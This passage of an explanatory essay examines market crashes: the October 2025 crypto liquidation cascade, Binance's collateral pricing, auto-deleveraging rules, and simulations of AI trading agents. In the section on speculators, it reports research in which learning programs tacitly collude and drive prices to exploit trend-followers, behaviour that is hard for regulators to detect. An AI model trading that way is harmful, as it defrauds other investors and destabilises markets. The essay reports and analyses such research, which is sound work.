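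Auto-deleveraging interrupts the chain of sales but can also restart it. Carla might be a market maker who owns 100 coins and went short only to offset the risk of holding them. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that exchanges closed such hedges on 10 October. A market maker who loses this hedge in a falling market has to sell coins, go short again or accept the risk, and has good reason to stop bidding.

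### Half an hour of liquidations

An unscheduled announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the cascade. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, dates its start to 20:50 UTC and puts the number of liquidated accounts at roughly 1.6 million. CoinGecko counts $6.93 billion of liquidations between 20:50 and 21:30, including $3.21 billion in the single minute of 21:15. The true totals may be higher. According to COIN360, Jeff Yan accused the big centralised exchanges of significantly underreporting their liquidations, though Yan co-founded a competitor, Hyperliquid.

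Hyperliquid records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can see which accounts it liquidated. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs its use of auto-deleveraging, most of which came in bursts between 21:16 and 21:21. The three main waves began at 21:16:05, 21:16:56 and 21:17:06, and closed about $177 million, $93 million and $387 million of positions. The day's total was $2.05 billion across 75 coins. Bitcoin and the other most heavily traded coins fell roughly 10–20% below their average for the day, and several smaller ones lost more than half their value.

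White, who writes a newsletter on cryptocurrency, points out that the market has no system-wide pause, so nothing like the five-second halt in E-mini futures trading in 2010 could interrupt the selling.

Ordinary trading programs could also make money or avoid losses by acting in ways that would worsen the crash. In *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026) trained a model on Binance's order book to predict prices three seconds ahead, then replayed the crash with two simulated strategies. One traded immediately on the model's predictions, went short for about 20 seconds and made a large profit. The other, a simple market maker, kept its spread constant, bought throughout the fall and lost heavily. A more capable market maker would have widened its spread or withdrawn, leaving fewer buyers for the exchanges' forced sales. The simulated orders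 had no effect on prices, so the exercise does not show how much such programs contributed to the crash. However, they warn that many firms selling on the same signal could turn a small dip into a crash.

### Binance's faults

Binance let customers use many coins as collateral, including USDe, a token designed to stay at $1. Pooling collateral saves traders money in calm markets, but FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that under stress it ties a whole portfolio to its weakest asset. Binance valued the collateral at prices from its own order book. During the crash, USDe fell to $0.65 there while it stayed at $0.99 on two other venues, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. At that price, Binance counted $1,000 of USDe margin as $650, so a customer could face liquidation even if their bet had not lost money.

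The program used the price Binance had set it to use, so the fault lay in the instruction. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly, quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, said that "good liquidation mechanisms don't trigger on flash crashes". Oramas (2025), in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*, reports that Binance later switched to valuing *wrapped* tokens, which represent other coins, by their conversion ratio.

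It is less clear whether the pricing rule deepened the main fall. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* says the market reached its low at 21:20–21:21 and that USDe and two other tokens dropped severely after 21:36. A later Binance report, reposted by MEXC, adds that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before those tokens lost their value. On that timing, the rule harmed many customers after the market had already reached its low.

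Binance had a financial interest in this version of events because it was facing claims for compensation. Garcia Seuma, relying on press coverage and a data company's report, links the start of the cascade at 20:50 to collateral losing value. Both accounts could be true if the tokens fell slightly at first and collapsed later. The pricing rule might then have contributed earlier than Binance says.

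Outages are a more plausible reason for a deeper fall. Qureshi said Binance was so unstable that market makers could not move their holdings, and Oramas reports that the disruption impaired arbitrage between exchanges. Sellers on Binance would then have had to rely on the buyers already there, much as the seller in 2010 did in the E-mini. White adds that Binance's site went down and that customers reported stop orders failing to trigger. Coinbase also had problems.

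The one outage with a published start and end only partly fits this explanation. According to AMBCrypto, transfers between customers' Binance accounts slowed from 21:18 to 21:51. The slowdown could have kept people from adding margin in time, but it began after the worst minute reported by CoinGecko and only two or three minutes before prices reached their low. Binance says its matching and liquidation systems ran without interruption.

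Baumgartner found that in the crash of May 2021, Binance's liquidation engine kept running while customers were locked out of their accounts. The gap between Binance's bitcoin price and other exchanges' prices was seven times as large as during a ten-day reference period before the crash.

Some small coins fell much further on Binance because the only bids left were limit orders that customers had placed years earlier, some in 2019, according to Finance Magnates' *Binance Blames “Display Issue” Behind Altcoin Crash to $0*. These orders had much the same effect as the one-cent stub quotes of 2010. Finance Magnates also reports that Binance automatically sold customers' collateral coins to cover their losses, which pushed those coins down further.

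Binance paid about $283 million over the collateral losses and acknowledged "technical issues", then announced another $300 million for liquidated customers (Bloomberg Government, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025). Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusation that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched" (Bloomberg Government, *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations*, 2026).

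Zhao is probably right about the trigger, and the collateral rule seems to have made the fall worse on Binance. Better software there would have protected many of its customers and perhaps made the fall smaller, but the tariff news and the borrowed positions on other exchanges would have remained.

### How many liquidations each liquidation caused

The popular account of the crash is a runaway loop of liquidations. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, examined seven cascades between May 2022 and October 2025, but had the data to measure the loop directly only for the last one, and only on Hyperliquid.

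The calculation multiplies the amount of forced selling that accompanies a 1% price fall by how far each dollar of that selling moves the price. The product is the feedback gain from liquidations alone. If the gain reaches 1, the cascade sustains itself. The middle columns below restate the study's estimates in more familiar units.

| Period (UTC) | Forced selling per 1% price fall | Price fall per $100 million of forced selling | Gain |
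|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $3.1 million | 1.0% | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $9.8 million | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | $58.7 million | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $6.8 million | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $0.1 million | 24% | 0.03 |

A gain of 0.2 would turn an initial 1% fall into a total fall of only 1.25%. After 21:20, each dollar of forced selling moved the price about six times as far as before, but a 1% fall came with only about a ninth as much forced selling, presumably because the exchange had already closed most of the vulnerable positions. About 88% of the forced sales that reached the order book after 20:50 did so by 21:20.

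Hyperliquid's design also reduced the gain, because a backstop fund absorbed 63% of the forced selling directly instead of sending it to the order book. At 21:19, the worst minute, the fund absorbed $576 million of the $641 million total. If that 63% had gone to the order book and moved the price at the same rate, the gain would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.2. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund had a higher gain.

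The estimate is still less certain than the table suggests. It implies that a dollar of forced selling moved the price only a third as far during the plunge as on the calm day before. Yet in the same study, the quoted cost of trading against Hyperliquid's order book rose by a factor of 3 to 9 during the cascade. The gain between 20:50 and 21:20 would be 0.6 with the calm day's price impact and about 1.8 with three times that impact. These alternatives are not better estimates, because quoted costs for modest orders may not apply to very large ones, but they show how much the gain depends on the uncertain price impact.

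Garcia Seuma also compared the $644 million of forced sales in the first half-hour with the $733 million over nearly 16 hours, which implies a gain of 0.12. This check is weak because it treats all sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock. Liquidations can trigger one another within seconds, so the $644 million may already include much of the chain reaction.

The measurement also leaves out stop orders and other voluntary selling. It covers only one exchange, although arbitrage spread price falls between exchanges. Garcia Seuma accepts that a low gain on one exchange does not rule out a stronger feedback loop across all of them.

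A separate test used data from all seven cascades. If the loop determined how bad a fall became, falls that started with a higher estimated gain should have grown more. Across 157 cases, they did not, although simulations suggested that the test had a 96% chance of detecting the effect. For most of the cascades, Garcia Seuma had to estimate the potential forced selling from the total value of open contracts, which does not show the prices at which liquidations would begin.

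In the study's alternative explanation, the damage depends on the size of the shock, the number of liquidation thresholds the price passes as it falls, and how much market makers withdraw. Feedback still matters, but the fall stops once the outside selling ends and no vulnerable positions remain.

### The search for a warning

A market that moves slowly towards a gain of 1 should show some warning signs. Near a tipping point, many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In a market, an unusually low price would tend to stay low for longer, so each deviation from the recent average would be more like the one before it.

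In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma looked for this in data on Binance's bitcoin contract from the one to three days before each of the same seven cascades. Because the results of such tests can depend on the choice of time windows, Garcia Seuma ran each test with 39 combinations of settings. The table gives the share of those combinations in which the similarity between successive deviations rose significantly.

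| Measure | August 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 72% | 3% | 10% |
| Total value of open contracts | 8% | 10% | 59% |
| Ratio of eager buying to eager selling | 3% | 26% | 74% |

Prices showed slowing-down before five of the seven cascades. The exceptions were February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. In October, slowing-down appeared in borrowing and order flow but not in prices, while August 2024 showed the opposite pattern. No measure showed slowing-down before every cascade.

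The ratio of eager buying to eager selling also became less variable before all six cascades with usable data. Garcia Seuma compared these cases with 300 ordinary periods and found that the pattern was very unlikely to be chance. However, two of the six looked much like ordinary periods when taken individually, so the pattern would be a poor warning of a cascade.

The absence of slowing-down in October fits a sudden shock to a heavily indebted market better than a gradual approach to instability. The gain may still have risen once the fall began, because a burst of news can drive away buyers and raise it within minutes. Seven cascades are too few to establish that sudden news explains the difference, and the tariff-related crash of April 2025 did show slowing-down in prices.

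### Fairer auto-deleveraging

Most exchanges choose which winning positions to close by ranking accounts on percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of the position relative to the trader's own money). They close the first account's position completely before moving to the next. The exchange BitMEX introduced this formula, and Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures is on exchanges that use it.

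Chitra proves that, under certain assumptions, no rule can keep the exchange solvent, protect its future revenue and treat traders fairly at once. One assumption is that losses in a crash far exceed what the exchange can set aside from fees. As the number of traders grows, the total shortfall outgrows even the largest winner's profit, so the exchange cannot guarantee that winner any fixed share of that profit. Taking from the biggest winners first restores solvency quickly but drives away customers who pay high fees, while spreading the loss keeps more of them but takes longer. Chitra also proves that taking the same percentage of everyone's profit is the only rule that meets three fairness conditions: larger winners stay ahead of smaller ones, scaling all the amounts up or down changes nothing, and nobody gains by splitting an account.

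Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid's closures cost winning traders $60.1 million, $45 million more than the $15.1 million needed. The excess depends on how one defines "needed". The $15.1 million is based on the gap between the market price and the price at which each position closed, whereas the losing accounts had a total shortfall of about $100 million. Campbell and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that many traders whose short positions were closed benefited, because the exchange closed them near the market's low.

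Campbell and colleagues try to minimise the exchange's risk of further losses. For a single coin, they prove that the best rule is to reduce the most heavily leveraged account until its leverage matches the next highest, then reduce both together, and so on. Suppose three winning traders each have $100 of their own money in their accounts and hold positions of $1,000, $600 and $300, and the exchange must close $600. If their percentage profits are equal, the exchange would close all $600 from the first position under the usual ranking, leaving $400, $600 and $300. Under the alternative, it would close $500 from the first and $100 from the second, leaving $500, $500 and $300, so the highest leverage would be 5 instead of 6.

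When applied to Hyperliquid's first wave, a version of the rule for many coins reduced the expected future shortfall from $538 million to $532 million. A full optimisation reduced it to $531 million but took about 32 hours to compute, while the simpler rule took under four seconds. An exchange could use the simpler rule during a crash, but it reduces the shortfall by only about 1%.

None of this work shows that fairer rules would make a cascade smaller. Chitra's comparison holds the price path fixed, and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), which tests several rules on the same event, does not model their effect on later liquidations, the order book or market makers. The most likely benefit would come from market makers. The many-coin version of Campbell and colleagues' rule closes less of a portfolio whose positions offset one another, so more market makers might keep their protection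 and go on bidding. But an exchange can account only for the positions it can see, and a market maker may hold the offsetting coins elsewhere.

Auto-deleveraging also starts too late to prevent the first fall. By 21:16, when Hyperliquid's first wave began, exchanges had already liquidated billions of dollars of positions. Limits on borrowing would act earlier. A 0.8% price fall uses up all the collateral when a position is 125 times the collateral, while at 10 times it takes a 10% fall.

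## Simulated markets with AI traders

The programs in the cases so far traded by rules that people had written. Newer *AI agents* work out their own orders. Some use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can take account of news as well as prices. Others learn a strategy through trial and error. Such agents might make crashes rarer, since a trader that recognises an absurdly low price should buy, or at least stop selling.

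Researchers have mostly used simulated markets to test whether crashes come from incompetent algorithms or from interactions between them. AI agents in these markets often keep prices close to an asset's true value when they have good information. They can also sell together and deepen a fall, and some skilful agents make money by destabilizing prices.

### AI agents with real accounts

Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The figure does not show how much money these accounts hold or how often they trade. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites the survey but notes that large-scale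 data on AI agents' trades do not yet exist.

The published designs are also far from ready for most professional trading. TradingAgents, the most widely used, took more than four minutes to decide in its fastest configuration, while high-frequency traders need less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven designs and found that none could send an order to a broker. Trading firms keep their systems secret, so some of those may be more advanced.

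Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents on brokerage accounts, including whether the agents trade alike. These concerns are informed judgements about a possible danger and do not show how large it is.

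Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe, because it processes information better and faster, relies on shared data, and gives each trader more reason to do what the others do. Such a model can show how AI might worsen a crisis, but not how often that would happen.

### A false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decide the same way. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of them among the strongest available by late 2026. Each model received descriptions of a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and chose to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

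| Model | Sold after the headline | Without a headline |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek | 100% | Sold in up to 89% of cases after a large fall, if the holding was already losing money |
| Gemini | 100% | Bought in up to 67% of cases after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sold in up to 33% if they were losing money |

A model that sold after the headline nearly always sold the whole holding in one order.

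In the simulated market, a single stock with a true value of $100 trades for an hour. *Value traders* buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that value. If someone sells steadily, the price should settle where the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore lower the price by about $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

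Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares together, but they sell faster. Each agent decides once every four minutes, the speed of TradingAgents, and the headline reaches 14 out of 15 of them. If all of those agents sell their shares, they sell 112,000 in four minutes, or 467 a second, and the same arithmetic gives a fall of just under 6%. The average fall was about 9.6%. It was probably larger because the agents sell in blocks of 300 shares and because the market is designed so that each sale moves the price up to five times as far when prices are volatile.

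Wang and Saxena counted any price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 400 agents, it caused one in every run, whichever model they used. Without agents, the same headline lowered the price by 0.1%.

The simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported, but the agents would all have to hold the same stock and use the same model.

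This crash resembles the 2008 fall in United Airlines shares, when programs traded on an old story as if it were new. The agents' investors ended up with 5.2% less than if they had held their shares, so each would have preferred an agent that looked for a second source. The crash was a case of incompetence, but hundreds of accounts had the same poor instruction, and correcting it in one of them would not have prevented the crash.

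Better judgement does seem possible. Wang and Saxena also showed the models false reports that had moved real markets. After two of these, Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always because the report needed confirmation. A market of Luna agents did not react to either report. But Luna sold every time after a third report, a fake press release from 2000.

### Selling into a fall that has already begun

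An agent can also make a crash worse when nobody is trying to mislead it. Wang and Saxena simulated an outside seller whose orders alone lower the price by 9.2%, which they say is roughly how far the market fell in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%.

The last column of the table gives the feedback gain that would account for the extra fall. This gain is only a summary, because the agents' responses change during the crash.

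| Agents in the market | Deepest fall | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | – |
| 400 Luna | 9.2% | 0 |
| 400 Gemini | 10.8% | 0.15 |
| 800 Gemini | 11.6% | 0.21 |
| 400, an equal mix of the three models | 12.8% | 0.28 |
| 200 DeepSeek | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 DeepSeek | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 DeepSeek | 23.7% | 0.61 |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding every minute | 35.9% | 0.74 |

How agents respond to falling prices depends heavily on the model. Luna agents ignore the fall and don't add to it, while DeepSeek agents sell once they have lost money. Gemini agents buy part of the dip but also sell some of their losing positions, and enough of these agents can still cause a crash. When an outside seller lowered the price by 2.6%, 600 Gemini agents turned this into a fall of at least 5% in 58% of runs, and 800 did so in 92%.

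The Gemini result is uncertain because the simulation relies on only nine answers from the model for each situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents caused a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The DeepSeek result is more certain, since the deepest fall with 400 agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% under resampling.

The bottom row of the table shows why deciding faster is not necessarily an improvement. Agents that decide every minute instead of every four minutes make no better decisions, but they sell while the outside seller is still lowering the price, so more shares reach the value traders at once.

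### Price bands, halts and loss limits

Wang and Saxena also tested price bands like those on US exchanges. In 300 runs with the false headline and either 200 or 400 agents, the bands never paused trading. The agents sold over about four minutes, slowly enough that the bands' five-minute reference price followed the market down. The bands did help in the 2010-sized crash, where they paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 12.9%.

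Two controls that do not depend on the language model worked much better. An automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. A hard loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of its position. With both in place, the price fell only 1.1% after the headline, and the agents no longer deepened either of the falls that began with an outside seller. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt of this kind, and none of the seven code releases enforces a loss limit outside the model.

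A loss limit can also do great harm if it sells the agent's shares instead of stopping its trading. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop order at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The stop orders set off a cascade of sales like the forced liquidations of October 2025.

The halts had a modest drawback. With 400 agents, they interrupted trading 0.6 times per calm hour if the agents used DeepSeek and 2.4 times if they used Gemini, whose purchases move the price more. But they did not trap investors in a stock whose true value had fallen. When the true value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and many of their investors sold near the bottom.

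The controls may work better in this simulation than they would in a real market. The simulated value traders keep buying however far the price falls, so stopping the agents mainly removes sellers. In the 2010 flash crash, many of the firms that paused trading were the ones other investors relied on to buy. Halting AI agents could similarly harm a market in which they had become the main buyers.

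### Abler models make more similar decisions

If agents are dangerous because they use the same model, using several models may not be enough to fix the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that models from different companies also tend to trade alike, and that the similarity is stronger among more capable models. "Capable" here means general ability, as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning and by users' ratings, not skill at trading.

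Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading situations and estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. They then compared the parts of the models' decisions that this gap did not explain. For example, if a model usually buys one share for each dollar of underpricing but buys 23 when the price is $20 too low, three shares are unexplained. Across all 21 pairs of models, these unexplained parts were more alike in pairs with higher average test scores. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

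Similarity limits how much traders' errors cancel out. If the unexplained part of each trader's decision has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between traders is *ρ*, the average over *N* traders has variance

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at roughly half of a single model's variance, which makes *ρ* about 0.48. With that value, averaging over ten traders leaves 53% of the original variance, and averaging over a thousand still leaves 48%.

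The link with capability needs more testing. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would make them look less similar even if they shared the same biases. The unexplained part is also not always an error. All the models saw the same price trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the agreement may reflect sensible use of that information.

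### Shared opinions and synchronised selling

Traders can hold similar opinions without all selling at the same time. Kohli distinguishes similar opinions from simultaneous selling in a simulation of AI wealth management, where agents invest in 20 large US companies for many clients. Each agent forms opinions about the shares and also follows an automatic risk rule. Under one such rule, an agent with a volatility target of 12% halves its client's holdings if the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 24%. Under another, the agent halves them after a loss of more than 15%.

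The opinions are much less varied than the number of clients suggests. With many clients, the equivalent number of independent investors is

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)],

where *h* is the share of variation in opinions that is specific to each client, *ρ* is the similarity between different companies' models, and *H* is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. Kohli takes *ρ* = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, assumes *h* = 0.4, and calculates *H* = 0.66 from chatbot use, of which one company had 80.5% in September 2026. The result is about 2.0. Splitting the market among a very large number of companies would raise it only to 3.5.

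Yet this similarity had almost no effect on market-wide falls in the simulation. An agent that prefers one share usually buys it by selling another, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same shares without making them leave the market. The risk rules, however, make agents sell nearly everything in proportion, at the same time.

Kohli measures the danger by a five-day fall so large that the agents cause a bigger one only 1% of the time. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%. That was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers, which acted on the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. The table shows how different remedies changed this fall.

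| Change | Effect on the 1-in-100 fall |
|---|---|
| Ten AI companies with equal market shares | No measurable change |
| Opinions tailored much more to each client | 6% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on agents' share of daily trading | 35% smaller |
| More varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The three effective remedies had no measurable cost to clients on average. Varying the settings worked best for rules based on volatility, and slower selling worked best for rules based on losses.

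Little of the selling in Kohli's market came from a chain reaction. Four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far, so each further round of selling lowers the price by less. Most agents were responding to the same outside turbulence rather than to one another's sales. A low feedback gain is therefore only limited reassurance, because traders who react alike to bad news can make the first fall larger.

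Shared opinions became dangerous when they were wrong. When the dominant company's agents became mistakenly pessimistic, the market fell by up to 1.05%. The same mistake at one of ten equal companies caused a fall of 0.19%. Variety among models therefore helps protect against one model's errors, but not against risk rules that all respond to the same signal.

Kohli also added the agents to replays of real crises. When they accounted for a tenth of the market, they deepened the 2020 decline by about 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 decline about 1.5 points shallower. The 2008 decline was slow enough for agents to sell early and buy back before the market reached its low, but the 2020 decline was too fast for this.

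The agents in this study are ordinary programs that imitate the opinions of language models. A more capable language model would give them better opinions but would not automatically change their risk rules, which are the most harmful part of the system. Each client has a good reason to want those rules.

### Speculators that learn to exploit trend-followers

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that sold into a crash lost money, so wiser agents would have been better for both their owners and the market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes Goldstein's work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which AI traders profit from behaviour that harms the market.

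The simulated traders are programs that learn by trial and error, using a method called *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation, and updates the table after each action it tries. In the first set of simulations, several programs act as speculators who receive information about an asset's value. If all of them trade heavily on it, the price moves quickly and little profit remains. The programs often learned to trade less heavily, as members of a cartel would, although they could not communicate.

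The programs arrived at this in two ways. When there was little random trading, a large price move revealed that someone had traded heavily. The other programs responded by trading heavily too, which made heavy trading unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs gave up on heavy trading after some bad luck and never discovered that it would have been profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". A better learner might avoid that mistake, but it would still have reason to use the first method. Both methods made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

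In the second set of simulations, the programs could plan ahead and anticipate how today's trades would affect later prices. These simulations also included trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together until the price reaches $108, and trend-followers then push it to $112. The speculators sell to the trend-followers at these high prices, and the price drops back to $105. The simulated programs learned this kind of pattern, which can also work in reverse, with speculators driving the price too low.

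*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why cooperation among speculators is difficult to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the group has little way to punish a member who failed to cooperate. The planning programs overcame both problems without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market substantially more fragile.

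This is the clearest case of skill creating fragility. No program is defective, and the owners would not change a profitable strategy unless the law made them. The trend-followers create the feedback, and the speculators profit from it by planning. The simpler programs, which only reacted to past results, did not produce this pattern. Regulators would also find this behavior hard to punish, since they normally look for communication or intent to prove collusion.

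It is unclear whether AI traders could learn this in a real market. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over well because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not know that it is in an experiment. That answers one common objection to laboratory studies, but a program can still learn a strategy that works only in the market where it was trained. In the simulation, speculators can train many times against trend-followers who never stop losing. Real trend-followers might run out of money, change their rules or learn to profit from the speculators. Researchers cannot yet check the results against real trades because they do not know which firms use which algorithms.

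### Markets that AI agents steadied

Other experiments found that AI agents steadied markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) repeated a well-known type of experiment in which people trade an asset of known value and usually produce a bubble followed by a crash. Language-model agents mostly traded close to the true value, whether they all used the same model or competed against different ones. Most models also forecast prices more accurately than people did. These results suggest that replacing human traders with AI agents could remove one source of crashes.

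Ross and colleagues found a similar benefit in a simulated market where a share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 and then dropped to $90. Each time they replaced more of the random traders with AI agents, prices followed the true value more closely. This happened with all three models they tested. The agents' similarity helped because they all bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive.

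The same similarity was harmful when the agents had bad information. In another version, every agent read commentary claiming that the reported value was 25–30% too high. When the true value rose to $120, an agent that believed the commentary would have put it at $92–96 and sold at $100. Prices were five to seven times as far from the true value when only AI agents traded as when random traders did. The commentary also told the agents to use the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily they follow instructions and does not show that they would believe every false story.

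Neither version shows that more capable models are worse for markets. Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest test scores but left the largest pricing errors when information was accurate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the lowest scores and left the smallest errors. Ross and colleagues attribute this to order size. Sonnet responded to the same mispricing more cautiously, with smaller orders, which does not mean it misunderstood the market.

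*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested three models in a classic experiment from 1962, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and human traders reliably reach an efficient outcome. The smallest and least capable model came closest to that outcome. The experiment did not test for crashes, but it gives another reason not to assume that models with higher test scores produce better markets.

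The type of AI also affects stability. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a comparison of language models with programs that learn by trial and error, in a setting where investors can withdraw their money early. The trial-and-error programs tended to move together, and often all withdrew too soon. The language models stayed closer to the best strategy under economic theory and did not overreact. This made them safer for stability, though their behaviour as a group was harder to predict.

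More variety among agents also reduced crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one minute to ten, the false headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. Giving agents five different investing styles reduced crashes with 200 agents from over 90% of runs to 4%, because some agents held on to their shares. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents.

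These changes raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but with different decision intervals, 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Variety in trading style could also make a crash worse, because one of the five styles was to follow price trends. Luna agents had previously ignored falling prices, but with the five styles, 400 of them deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. Variety therefore steadies a market only if it adds traders who buy or wait when others sell.

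### Missing buyers, memory and market makers

The simulations leave out much of what ends real crashes. In 2010, buying by long-term investors lifted prices again. Wang and Saxena model such investors with a fixed formula, and Kohli models everyone except the agents with a rule for how far orders move prices. Real buyers may hesitate when they do not understand why prices fell, or buy heavily when they recognise a bargain. None of these simulations shows which would happen in a market full of AI agents.

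Most of the simulated traders also do not learn from losing money. An owner whose agent sold at the bottom would probably change its instructions or switch it off, as many people did with their programs in 1987. This could make a second crash of the same kind less likely, but would come too late to help in a crash that lasts ten minutes. Wang and Saxena tested whether agents behave differently when they see the effects of their own sales. They had Luna make a new decision for every agent after the headline, and the market crashed as often as before, in 14 of 15 runs.

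The most serious omission is realistic market makers. In Ross and colleagues' market, one market maker always keeps the same spread and never leaves. Market makers that can withdraw could make the simulated crashes deeper. The simulations also contain few AI agents designed to look for bargains, and adding more could make crashes shallower. It is therefore unclear whether the simulations overstate or understate the depth of crashes.

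*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market whose participants include market makers that withdraw when prices become volatile and traders who buy after deep falls. Before the simulation, a language model suggested how each type of trader might behave, based on data from 66 sharp falls in bitcoin, but it did not trade itself. With these suggestions, 17.6% of runs ended in a crash, compared with 0.8% when the researchers drew the traders' behaviour at random from a broad range. The crash rate in a simulated market thus depends heavily on what its designers assume about the traders, and real AI agents have not yet traded enough for anyone to check those assumptions.

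## What the cases share, and where better software would have helped

The table lists the main cases and gives a judgement on whether a fix at one firm would have prevented each.

| Case | Trigger | Main amplifier | Defect or poor instruction | Would a fix at one firm have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Hasty sale of 75,000 futures contracts | Firms reaching their limits or pausing together | Poor instruction: no price limit | Probably |
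| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | None identified | Defect | Yes |
| Treasury bonds, 2014 | Unknown | Market makers offering less while other programs chased the price | Self-trading, with uncertain effect | Probably not |
| Exchange-traded funds, 2015 | Worldwide fall in share prices | Missing prices and absent arbitrageurs | Stop orders with no minimum price; an index based on old prices | No, but one fix might have limited it |
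| Sterling, 2016 | Unknown | Option hedging and dealers withdrawing | Alleged panic selling by one bank's trader | Probably not |
| Mini flash crashes | Often one large order | Gaps in the order book | Often a poor instruction | In many cases |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Mistyped order | Unclear, probably stop orders | Poor instruction | Yes |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Tariff announcement | Forced liquidation and missing buyers | Binance's collateral prices and outages | No |
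| Simulated AI agents, 2026 | False headline | Hundreds of agents selling alike | Poor instruction that all of them shared | No |

In the cases where a fix at one firm would have worked, the mistake was in what triggered the crash. Most of what amplified the crashes was software working as its owners intended. Binance's collateral rule is a partial exception, as is the 2010 selling program, which may have sped up in response to its own sales.

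The last column is hardest to fill in for 2010. A price limit would probably have prevented the crash that afternoon, but another large sale could have set off a similar one later. Suppose a mistake large enough to crash a fragile market happens once every two years, and a sensible order of the same size happens once every four. Eliminating the mistakes would reduce crashes from three every four years to one.

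The most useful fix for August 2015 was outside the trading firms, in how the S&P 500 was calculated. The triggers in 2014 and 2016 are unknown, and each could have been a mistake. Knight's row lists no amplifier, but this is also weak evidence because the firm's error barely moved the index.

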